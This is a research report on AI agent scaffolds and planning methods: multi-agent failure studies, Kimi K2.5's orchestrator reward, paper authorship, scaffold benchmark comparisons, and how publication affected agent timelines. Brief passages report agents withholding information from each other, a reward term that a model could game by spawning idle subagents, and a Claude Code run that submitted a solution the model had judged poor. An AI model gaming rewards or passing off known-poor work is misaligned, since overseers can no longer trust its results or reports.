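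Devin can now also manage other Devins that work in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. This partly conflicts with the rule about writing, since several agents change code at once, although each has a separate part of a larger job. Cognition still considers loosely organised groups of agents "mostly a distraction".

### When more agents help

Cemri and colleagues examined failures more systematically in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They read run records from systems including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 (a continuation of AutoGen) and sorted the failures into 14 types. Just over 40% came from the system's design or instructions, such as an agent ignoring its role or not knowing when to stop. About a third arose between agents, such as when one withheld information or ignored another's advice. Most of the rest came from missing or poor checks of the finished work.

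These results support Yan's concern about communication but also show that communication is only part of the problem. A single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. Cemri and colleagues didn't compare teams with single agents on the same tasks, so we can't tell from their study how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using models from three companies and keeping the tools and token budgets the same. On a financial analysis benchmark, a team with a central orchestrator scored about 81% higher than the single agent, in relative terms. On PlanCraft, which requires a sequence of steps to craft items in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

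Financial analysis can often be split into separate questions, so each agent can use its tokens on a different one. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the items made in earlier steps, and messages between agents use up tokens that a single agent could use on the plan. This comparison is better evidence of the value of dividing the work than Anthropic's 90.2% figure, because the token budget kept the teams from winning simply by using more tokens.

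Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. This threshold comes from only four benchmarks and shouldn't be treated as a general rule, but it fits the experience of the coding companies, which have found extra agents more useful for reading and reviewing than for writing one program together. A stronger model has less to gain from help with a task it can already do, but may still run out of context or time on a very large one.

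### Training the orchestrator

In the systems described so far, developers mostly used prompts and code to teach agents how to delegate. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in January 2026, to delegate. In its Agent Swarm mode, the model can direct up to 100 subagents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls in total.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes reinforcement learning in which only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. If everything learned at once, it would be hard to tell whether a good answer came from sensible delegation or from a subagent that happened to do well despite a poor brief. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

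*r* = *r*ₚₑᵣf + *λ*₁*r*ₚₐᵣₐₗₗₑₗ + *λ*₂*r*fᵢₙᵢₛₕ

The first part depends on the quality of the final result. The second rewards starting subagents, because the model otherwise tends to do everything itself. A model could exploit this by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so the third part rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the final result.

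Moonshot also measures the length of a run by its slowest path. At each stage it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (*S*ₘₐᵢₙ,ₜ + maxᵢ *S*ᵢ,ₜ)

If the orchestrator takes two steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 20, the run has 44 steps but only 22 critical steps, the orchestrator's two plus the longest subagent's 20. A limit on critical steps encourages the model to divide work evenly, because adding subagents saves no time if one of them still has most of the work.

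With the swarm, K2.5's score on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many facts of the same kind, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Both benchmarks suit parallel searching, and the swarm could do much more work in total, so these gains are weak evidence of how well the swarm would do at coding.

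The report is good evidence that a company has moved orchestration from the scaffold into training. The evidence that OpenAI has done the same is only suggestive. Barbaste and colleagues found that "ultra", the highest reasoning setting in Codex, also turns on automatic delegation, but OpenAI could have achieved that with training, instructions or both.

Kimi K2.5 also brings back something like the job titles given to agents in 2023. Its orchestrator can create specialists, such as a physics researcher or a fact checker, and write their instructions. In CAMEL, a person chose the two roles before the conversation began, whereas K2.5 chooses roles during the task and can also work without them.

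## Did the influential methods come from companies or universities?

Most of the best-known methods came from universities and companies working together. Of the 14 papers covered here, 11 list at least one author at a company, but only four list a company author first. Google researchers co-wrote six of the papers, and none of the 14 lists an author at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who wrote the papers

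The affiliations below come from each paper's first page, and the note about an internship comes from Voyager's acknowledgements. In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work.

| Method | Date | First author | Other affiliations | Internship or visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpads | Nov 2021 | MIT and Google | Google | MIT student visiting Google |
| Chain-of-thought | Jan 2022 | Google | None | None stated |
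| "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | University of Tokyo | Google | None stated |
| ReAct | Oct 2022 | Princeton | Google | Google internship |
| Reflexion | Mar 2023 | Northeastern | MIT, Princeton | None stated |
| Self-Refine | Mar 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Two universities, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Google | None stated |
| CAMEL | Mar 2023 | KAUST, a Saudi university | None | None stated |
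| LLM+P | Apr 2023 | UT Austin | SUNY Binghamton, Sony AI | None stated |
| Tree of Thoughts | May 2023 | Princeton | Google DeepMind | None stated |
| Voyager | May 2023 | NVIDIA | Caltech, UT Austin, Stanford, UW Madison | NVIDIA internship |
| ChatDev | Jul 2023 | Tsinghua | Sydney, BUPT (Beijing), the company Modelbest | None stated |
| MetaGPT | Aug 2023 | The company DeepWisdom | KAUST and six other universities or institutes | None stated |
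| AutoGen | Aug 2023 | Penn State | Microsoft, University of Washington, Xidian | None stated |
| LATS | Oct 2023 | University of Illinois | Lapis Labs | None stated |

The industry share depends heavily on what counts as a company method.

| Rule | Methods | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any author at a company | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Any author at a company that sells frontier agents | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| First author at a company | 4 of 14 | 29% |

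Only two of the methods (14%), scratchpads and chain-of-thought, had a first author at a company that sells frontier agents. Someone could accurately describe the same papers as mostly industrial or mostly academic, depending on how they count affiliations.

Small decisions also change the counts. The second rule includes Microsoft because it owns GitHub Copilot, although Copilot has relied heavily on other companies' models. Without Microsoft, the count falls to six. Zhou, the first author of the LATS paper, belonged to both the University of Illinois and Lapis Labs, but Zhou and colleagues don't explain what Lapis Labs is. If it's a company, the first rule gives 12 methods and the third gives five.

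The first rule overstates the role of companies. Self-Refine lists only three of its 16 authors at companies. LLM+P's only link to industry is Peter Stone, whom the paper lists at both UT Austin and Sony AI.

The first-author rule can also go wrong in the other direction. It counts *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) as a university method because the first author was at Penn State, but nine of the 14 authors, including the corresponding author, were at Microsoft. MetaGPT counts as a company method only because of the order of its first two authors. Hong and colleagues note that the two contributed equally, and the second was at KAUST.

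### Students with a foot in each

ReAct and Voyager show how arbitrary the first-author rule can be. Both had a first author who did the work as a company intern. ReAct counts as a university method because its first page lists Shunyu Yao at Princeton and mentions his Google internship in a footnote. Voyager counts as a company method because its first page lists Guanzhi Wang at NVIDIA, although he also had a Caltech fellowship.

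ReAct was joint work between Google and Princeton. Five of its seven authors worked at Google, and the main experiments ran on the largest version of Google's PaLM model, which outsiders couldn't use at the time. The other two authors, Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, were at Princeton.

The share of papers with a company first author is 14% if interns and visiting students count as university researchers, because scratchpads and Voyager drop out, leaving chain-of-thought and MetaGPT. It is 36% if they count as company researchers, because ReAct joins the original four. Neither figure accounts for how Lapis Labs is classified.

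Tree of Thoughts has a similar mix of authors to ReAct, with three at Princeton and four at Google DeepMind, but its first page mentions no internship. Six of the seven also co-wrote ReAct. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4, so Google researchers helped show what a competitor's model could do.

Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues at Northeastern, MIT and Princeton, is the clearest university case among these four. But it built on ReAct, and two Princeton researchers, Yao and Narasimhan, worked on ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion, so the three papers are not independent examples of where methods come from.

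University researchers also depended on companies for models. At least 11 of the 14 papers include experiments with OpenAI models. A small team could contribute because most of these methods required no training, only prompts and some code. Shinn and colleagues present this as an advantage over conventional reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computing power and time. The cost of using a model could still matter, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 for Voyager's simpler text tasks.

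A table of training methods might include more work from companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot wrote the most detailed accounts discussed so far of how reasoning models and agents are trained. Universities can still train small models, as the Agent-Reflex project did, but they can rarely afford reinforcement learning on the largest ones.

### A list of famous papers

These 14 methods are a poor sample of the ideas developers might have used. They are here because people still talk about them, and a company's name may have helped some of them become famous.

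Macedo's history of agent methods, compiled for a different purpose, includes 11 of the 14 papers and omits scratchpads, "Let's think step by step" and CAMEL. Among the 11, the industry share is 82% under the first rule, 45% under the second and 27% under the third, so the pattern doesn't depend on the three omitted papers. This is a weak check, though, because Macedo was also choosing well-known work.

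Other reasonable choices would make more difference. The table leaves out WebGPT and OpenAI's work on process supervision, neither of which is usually called a planning method. Both had first authors at OpenAI. Including them would add OpenAI to the table and raise the share of company first authors from 29% to 38%.

Because the table lists papers, it also omits methods that companies developed but never wrote up as research. Anthropic, for example, introduced its skills format in a product announcement, and many engineers probably improved their agents without telling anyone outside the company.

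Industry seems unusually prominent in this list. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry co-author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. The comparable figure for the 14 methods is 79%. Part of the gap may come from choosing famous papers, and part from the subject, since the work required large language models and companies had nearly all of them. The paper also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

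Neither figure directly measures who comes up with algorithmic advances, because a conference paper may have no influence and a company can build a very large model mostly from other people's ideas. The data also end before most of the 14 papers appeared.

Even an accurate count of affiliations would leave out the older sources of an idea. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues trace their approach to work on problem solving that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s. The formula that LATS uses to choose branches comes from a 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvári.

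Later methods also mix academic and industrial sources. ChatDev, a Tsinghua-led project, took its prompts from CAMEL, which Li and colleagues developed entirely at KAUST. The agents in MetaGPT, a company-led project, follow ReAct.

It makes sense to give more weight to methods with a documented descendant in a product or developer tool, since the question is about influence. Chain-of-thought, ReAct and AutoGen each have one, and all three had company authors. CAMEL and Reflexion, which had no company authors, have documented descendants in research, but the commercial agents examined so far show only resemblances to them. Three cases are too few to show that company authors made adoption more likely.

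### Where the authors went

Jason Wei moved from Google to OpenAI, where he worked on o1, and Yao joined OpenAI around the time of o1's release. In July 2025, Wired reported that Wei was leaving for Meta along with his o1 colleague Hyung Won Chung. Yao also left, and Tencent named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

OpenAI's staff could read about chain-of-thought prompting before Wei joined the company. Wei and colleagues posted their paper while he was still at Google, and it included tests on two OpenAI model families, GPT-3 and Codex (an earlier coding model with the same name as today's agent). His arrival may have helped OpenAI use the idea better or sooner, though this is harder to establish. A researcher who changes jobs can bring knowledge that a paper leaves out, such as which versions failed and which details mattered.

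A researcher's move to another employer matters more when the work is secret, as much of o1's training was. An outside company could learn the details only by working them out or by talking to people who knew them. Wei and Chung presumably knew some of them when they left for Meta. Confidentiality agreements may have limited what the two researchers could share, but they would still have known which general approaches were worth trying.

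Publication can also help a researcher move to a company. ReAct and Tree of Thoughts made Yao well known among people who build agents, which probably made him more attractive to OpenAI. If he then improved its agents, the papers contributed by helping the company find him, even if nobody there used their designs. The effects of the paper and the hire are hard to separate in such cases.

University and company researchers also shared knowledge through visits and informal help. Maxwell Nye was an MIT student when he led the scratchpad work and, according to the paper, did most of it while visiting Google. Kojima and colleagues, the Tokyo team behind "Let's think step by step", thanked Wei and his Google colleague Denny Zhou for help with running PaLM. They also list their co-author Machel Reid at Google, with a note that he did the work while at the University of Tokyo. Through these contacts,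 some people at Google knew about the results before the papers came out.

### When a rival benefits

A spillover occurs when one organisation uses knowledge that another produced and published, instead of doing the original work itself. The producer can be a university or a company.

Google paid the researchers who developed chain-of-thought prompting and provided the computers that ran PaLM. Their paper showed that the same prompt tripled GPT-3's score on grade-school maths problems, so OpenAI learned how to get more out of its own model without paying for the research. This was a spillover, just as it would have been if the paper had come from a university such as Princeton.

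Google supported the research behind ReAct, but the method may have been even more useful to its competitor OpenAI. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 outperformed Google's PaLM with ReAct in some additional tests.

Whether the use of a method counts as a spillover depends on who uses it. Google using chain-of-thought in its own products would be internal development, but OpenAI's use is a spillover. Microsoft's use of AutoGen is mostly internal, except for what its university authors contributed. Alibaba's use of ReAct is a clear spillover because none of ReAct's authors worked there.

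Counting only university research as a source of spillovers would exclude chain-of-thought, which has perhaps had the widest influence of the 14 methods. It would also make collaborations such as ReAct impossible to classify, because Princeton's contribution can't be separated from the rest of the work.

Google has applied for a patent on chain-of-thought prompting. If it obtained the patent and charged competitors to use the method, they would still be using Google's research, but no longer for free.

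Researchers also build on commercial products. Wu and colleagues, from Microsoft and several universities, explain that an AutoGen agent can hand control from a model to ordinary code through a function call. They cite OpenAI's announcement of that feature from two months earlier, and any of OpenAI's competitors could read their paper.

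## How much do these methods add to the abilities of current models?

In 2023, adding a published planning method could raise a model's benchmark score as much as training the model with ten times the computing power. Tests from 2026 give conflicting results. On METR's software tasks, Claude Code and Codex did no better than general-purpose scaffolds. On questions that need web research, changing the scaffold raised one model's score by up to 28 percentage points. These tests compare whole scaffolds, so they can't separate the effect of planning from the effects of tools, prompts and context handling.

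### Gains measured in training compute

A five-point gain on a maths benchmark is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a coding benchmark. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p*, and a new technique raises its score to *p*\*. If a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to reach *p*\*, then

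compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, improved PaLM's score on GSM8K more than using about nine times as much training compute did. Google trained the 62-billion-parameter and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM on the same amount of text, so their training compute differed roughly in proportion to their size (540/62 ≈ 8.7). The smaller version with chain-of-thought prompting outscored the larger one without it.

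The estimate for LATS, the tree-search agent, was more than a tenfold increase in training compute. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. Extra training improves a model at almost everything, while a scaffold helps mainly on tasks that suit it, so this result doesn't show that LATS made GPT-3.5 as good as GPT-4 in general. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem, which might be acceptable for a few hard problems but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

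Tree search probably accounts for only part of LATS's advantage over GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 had to write each program in one attempt, while LATS could run tests and revise. Reflexion also used tests and retries but no tree search, and with GPT-4 it did almost as well as LATS.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had too little to estimate a gain for Tree of Thoughts. They also couldn't give a meaningful figure for agents such as Voyager, since a model on its own can't play Minecraft. For chain-of-thought, they found smaller gains when they used results from newer models. This could be an early sign that the technique helps less as models improve, but the newer results also came from different datasets.

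### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it on half its attempts. METR normally uses two scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop and a more elaborate one called Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has an adviser suggest a strategy, several subagents propose actions and several others rate them. It then carries out only the best-rated action. This amounts to a search one step deep, so Triframe is closer to Tree of Thoughts than Codex is.

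In early 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. To see how much the results depended on chance, it used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random samples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe did better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

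The test could have missed a fairly large effect. In January, METR (2026) reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Using the same tasks for both scaffolds should reduce that uncertainty, but the test could still miss an improvement of 20% or 30%.

The conditions also didn't suit the commercial products, which people mostly use interactively. METR ran them without a user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may put too much weight on completing list items. If so, a to-do list could sometimes make results worse.

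A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the result. METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might have done better in Codex, though METR doubts it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

### Five models with three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered his predictions in advance, then gave five models 139 questions, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

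- **ReAct:** a single agent works without a separate planner.
- **Planner, actor and rater:** the planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- **Planner then executor:** the model writes a full plan without using tools, then follows it in a fresh context.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

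| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus 4.7, when the affected runs are left out. It falls to 14 if they count as wrong answers. Counting them as wrong lowers the scaffold's score for a fault it didn't cause, but leaving them out may have removed some of the harder attempts, because the fault arose when the agent fetched web pages.

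ReAct also lacked a text editor and used a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, so its lower scores don't necessarily come from the lack of a planner. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and for Opus their scores differed by only one to four points, depending on how Starace treated the faulty runs. But both include a planner, so comparing them doesn't show how much planning adds.

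Even with the same tools, the choice of scaffold greatly affected how some models performed. Gemini scored 11 points higher with a single plan at the start, while Haiku scored 26 points lower. A company that chose its scaffold by testing one of these models could easily make the other perform worse.

Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off, so a separate planner may have done work that the models could have done in their own chains of thought. The gains would probably be smaller in a product that leaves reasoning on.

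His prediction that planning first would help most with questions about attached files was wrong. But the planning scaffolds did make fewer tool calls. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 per attempt, compared with about nine for the planner, actor and rater and six for the planner then executor.

### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

IBM's *General Agent Evaluation* (2026) combined five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, covering software engineering, customer service, research and personal assistance. Changing the agent design moved a single model's results by up to 12 percentage points, but the choice of model had a much larger effect. In an earlier version with only three models, model choice explained 85 times as much variance as agent design. The later abstract doesn't include that ratio, which would depend heavily on which models were tested. Including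 one very weak model, for example, would inflate it.

Averaging across models can also cancel out differences between agents. If agent A beats agent B by 12 points with one model and loses by 12 points with another, agent design has no average effect, even though the choice of agent matters to a developer using either model.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents. For each benchmark, the leaderboard typically includes results from a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts by writing Python code, and a specialist scaffold. They first predicted scores from price and benchmark alone. Adding the name of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the name of the model.

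In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in AI algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of that progress.

Controlling for price explains much of the conflict with IBM's result. Suppose one model scores 50% at $0.20 per task and another scores 80% at $2. The more expensive model leads by 30 points, but controlling for price attributes some of that lead to the usual benefit of spending more, which leaves less for the choice of model to explain. A scaffold that gets the same score with a tenth of the tokens looks much better when price is controlled for, but no different when only scores are compared. A developer could therefore get the highest score by changing the model and save the most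 money by changing the scaffold.

The hundredfold figure may overstate the savings in practice. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, its costs exclude discounts for caching, the reuse of earlier computation. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), so an agent that keeps resending a long history is much cheaper to run than the leaderboard suggests. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted, meaning they suit their own benchmark and wouldn't help much elsewhere.

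The studies also compared different kinds of scaffold.

| Study | What it compared | How it treated cost | Did the scaffolds suit one benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Commercial products with METR's usual scaffolds | Same token budget for each model in both scaffolds, plus a larger-budget check | No |
| Starace | ReAct with two planning scaffolds | Reported separately from accuracy | Partly, since the planning prompts stress answer formats |
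| *General Agent Evaluation* | Five general-purpose agent designs | Headline result compares scores alone | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly specialist scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold | Controlled for price | Mostly yes |

Gundlach and colleagues mainly measured specialist scaffolds on the benchmarks they were built for, where their advantage should be largest. Two good general-purpose scaffolds running the same model should differ less in performance, which fits METR's result. The type of task probably matters too. AI companies train their models heavily on software work, so a scaffold may help less there than on GAIA's questions.

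### What does planning itself contribute?

A direct test would run the same agent with and without one planning method, keeping the tools, other instructions, context handling and token budget fixed. None of the four studies did this. Claude Code, for instance, differs from METR's ReAct loop in its subagents, to-do lists and much longer prompts, and Anthropic has optimised it for Claude. If the two score equally, it could be that none of these differences helps, or that one helps and another hurts.

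Gundlach and colleagues write that their data aren't detailed enough to separate the effects of the components. Their closest evidence on self-correction comes from ScienceAgentBench, where models were consistently more accurate and cheaper to run with a "self-debug" agent than with the general-purpose scaffold. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback from running code is useful. But the two agents may differ in other ways, so debugging may not account for the whole gain.

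Anthropic has published some measurements of individual components, mostly on BrowseComp, the benchmark that tests finding obscure facts. Letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output, so that it read only the relevant parts, raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Letting it start subagents improved on the best single-agent result by 2.8%. On a related benchmark, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for saving notes raised its score from 60.4% to 67.2%.

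The largest of these gains came from better handling of context, which someone comparing whole scaffolds could easily mistake for better planning. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and only on search tasks, and subagents might help more on tasks with more independent parts.

### Do models absorb their scaffolds?

Many developers expect scaffolds to matter less as models learn to do the same work themselves. Coding agents seem to be a good example. In 2024, the university project SWE-agent gave models special tools for viewing and editing code. Its developers later released mini-swe-agent, which has a main class of only about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the standard command line bash. mini-swe-agent's *Nano SWE Agent* page reports a score of 74% with Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In late 2024, the best score was 49%, from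 Claude 3.5 Sonnet with bash and a text editor.

SWE-agent's developers now consider many of its special tools unnecessary, but they have kept the agent loop. SWE-bench uses mini-swe-agent to compare models and describes it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

High scores with a simple scaffold don't by themselves prove that models can now do alone what a complicated scaffold used to help them do. A direct test would run an old and a new model with both scaffolds and check whether the complicated one adds less to the new model. METR's tests, which come fairly close to this, found no clear advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5. But METR had seen no major improvement with the older Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 either, so its tests don't show that the gain has shrunk.

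A scaffold's gain could shrink as models improve partly because it is measured in percentage points. Suppose a scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 2.25. A model that solves 40% of the tasks alone will solve 60% with the scaffold, but a model that starts at 90% will reach only about 95%. The gain falls from 20 points to about five, even though the scaffold improves the odds by the same factor. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues used a scale based on the logarithm of the odds.

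SWE-bench Verified also has weaknesses as evidence that models have absorbed these methods. Epoch AI, a research group, says there's a high risk that models saw the problems or their solutions in training. It adds that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour. A simple loop might do well on them and still fall short on a project that takes several days.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

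Anthropic has described how it simplified one of its scaffolds as its models improved. The scaffold, which an Anthropic engineer explained in a March 2026 post, used three agents to build complete applications from a short request. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator used the finished program and reported faults.

The engineer asked both this scaffold and a single agent, each running Opus 4.5, for a program that lets people make simple video games. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much, but its game could be played, while the characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to input. This is one example, judged by the person who built the scaffold, so it is better evidence of what such a scaffold can do than of how often it helps.

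The engineer then tried to simplify it. A first, drastic cut made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. These are the main changes:

- **Context resets:** Sonnet 4.5 often hurried to finish as its context window filled up. An earlier scaffold had dealt with this by starting a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 largely stopped hurrying, so the engineer dropped the resets.
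- **Sprints:** The generator had worked on one feature at a time. With Opus 4.6, it could work coherently for more than two hours without this structure.
- **Planner:** The engineer kept it, because the generator built programs with fewer features when it had only the original request.
- **Evaluator:** It stayed too, but it no longer checked every sprint and instead reviewed the program near the end.

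The evaluator was still useful with Opus 4.6. When the agents built a music program, the evaluator found that the record button didn't capture sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for only when the model can't do the task reliably alone.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the context resets "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. The resets had compensated for a particular weakness, and Anthropic doesn't say that it trained the newer model to perform them itself. With chain-of-thought, by contrast, companies trained models to produce the reasoning that people once had to request. Both changes let a developer delete part of a scaffold, but only chain-of-thought is a clear case of a model learning a published method.

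Claude Code has changed in a similar way. According to daily.dev's summary of a post by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, the company replaced the product's to-do tool with a task tool as models improved and coordination between agents became more important. Planning support changed form but didn't disappear. ZenML reports a Claude Code developer's estimate that scaffolding typically improves performance in a particular area by 10% to 20%, and that the next model often wipes out the gain. The estimate is a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't a controlled measurement.

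Some parts of a scaffold become more useful with a better model, such as compaction, which replaces an agent's older history with a summary. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models benefited more because they were better at choosing what to keep.

Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. On the easier questions, where Opus got more than 80% right with every scaffold, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and three for Opus. On the harder ones, where Opus's ReAct score left plenty of room for improvement, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Parallel attempts and extra agents also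 tend to add least where a single agent already does well.

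## How much sooner did capable agents arrive because these methods were published?

Nobody has measured how much sooner capable agents arrived because researchers published these methods. For the leading companies, a reasonable guess is between nothing and a few months per method. Publishing a method that greatly raises a model's scores may not bring a product any closer, because the company might have had the same idea in time anyway. Several groups discovered chain-of-thought independently, and most of the products came at least two years after the papers, which suggests that companies were mainly waiting for something else. Smaller rivals and open-weight developers probably gained more. Publicity may also have drawn investment into AI, but that effect is very hard to quantify.

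### A calculation for chain-of-thought

Acceleration is the difference between two dates:

acceleration = deployment date without publication − actual deployment date

For OpenAI's o1, the actual date is September 2024. The other date has to come from assumptions, and two of them matter most. Let *w* be the average wait before someone else finds the same idea and the company hears about it. Let *s* be the slack, meaning how late the idea could have arrived without delaying the product, because the company was also waiting for a stronger model or more computing power. If the next discovery comes *x* months late, the product slips by *x* − *s* months, or not at all if *x* is smaller than *s*. If discoveries turn up at random at a steady average rate, then

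expected acceleration = *w* e^(−*s*/*w*)

The history of chain-of-thought supports very different values of *w*. AI Dungeon players found the trick in July 2020, and Wei and colleagues posted their paper 18 months later, in January 2022. If companies would have noticed only a paper like theirs, the next one might also have taken 18 months. But *NN Inner Monologue* lists EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, as another early rediscoverer. Counting EleutherAI, the players and the scratchpad team, there were three discoveries in those 18 months, or one every six months.

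Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, gives a much shorter interval. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he writes that chain-of-thought appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. That puts *w* at about one month. The table shows the expected acceleration in months.

| Average wait (*w*) | No slack | 6 months of slack | 12 months of slack |
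|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 18 | 12.9 | 9.2 |

OpenAI released o1 32 months after the chain-of-thought paper. Suppose 20 of those months went to work that needed the idea, and the other 12 to waiting for other things. If *w* is six months, the paper would then have brought o1 forward by less than a month.

The six-month row seems the most realistic, as a rough estimate. The one-month row is based on people who noticed the trick in a game, but few of them could have persuaded a company to train a model on it. The 18-month row doesn't account for the scratchpad paper, which was already public and had authors at Google.

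These figures are all rough. Some of the discoveries may not have been independent, since GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely. The calculation also considers only the effect of removing one paper on one product. ReAct built on chain-of-thought nine months later, so it might also have come later without the chain-of-thought paper.

Publishing these methods may have barely sped up OpenAI's work. Christiano writes that people there discussed chain-of-thought before the company had trained GPT-3. This is one former employee's recollection, and people can discuss an idea without knowing whether it works. Wei and colleagues measured how much chain-of-thought helped and found that it needed a large model. Those findings may have been more useful to OpenAI than the idea itself.

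### The argument on LessWrong

The AI safety company Conjecture took nearly the opposite view of chain-of-thought in its February 2023 post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. It criticised safety researchers who justify making AI more capable. One justification is that somebody else would soon do the same work. Another is that it reduces "overhang", the gap between what existing models could do and what people get out of them, and so prevents a sudden jump in capabilities later.

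Conjecture argued that chain-of-thought was known only to a small group around AI Dungeon for a few years (the dates above suggest about a year and a half). Once the idea was widely known, AI companies fine-tuned models to use it and the models improved significantly. Conjecture concluded that the delay had "drastically slowed down progress".

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, asked in the LessWrong comments why anyone should believe this. Conjecture named him in its reply, so the comment is clearly his. A longer rebuttal is probably Christiano's, because its author appears to be the commenter who defends a quotation from Christiano in the first person and gives an estimate that Christiano published under his own name later that year.

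This critic thought the slow spread of chain-of-thought had "almost ~0 effect on timelines". The critic argued that the method became popular when models became good enough to use it, around the time of PaLM, that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it, and that people inside AI companies had discussed it many times. The critic also questioned whether fine-tuning on chains of thought had produced any large improvement, and said it wasn't part of ChatGPT, Codex or AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests.

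Conjecture answered that many groups had started to fine-tune on chains of thought, that the method made models more useful for companies' own research, and that outsiders didn't know what OpenAI had used in ChatGPT. It also said that chain-of-thought had an indirect effect by making models look more impressive, which brought in customers, attention and money, and that money has longer to produce results when it arrives earlier. The critic partly agreed, and thought that any effect of the delay must have come through investment.

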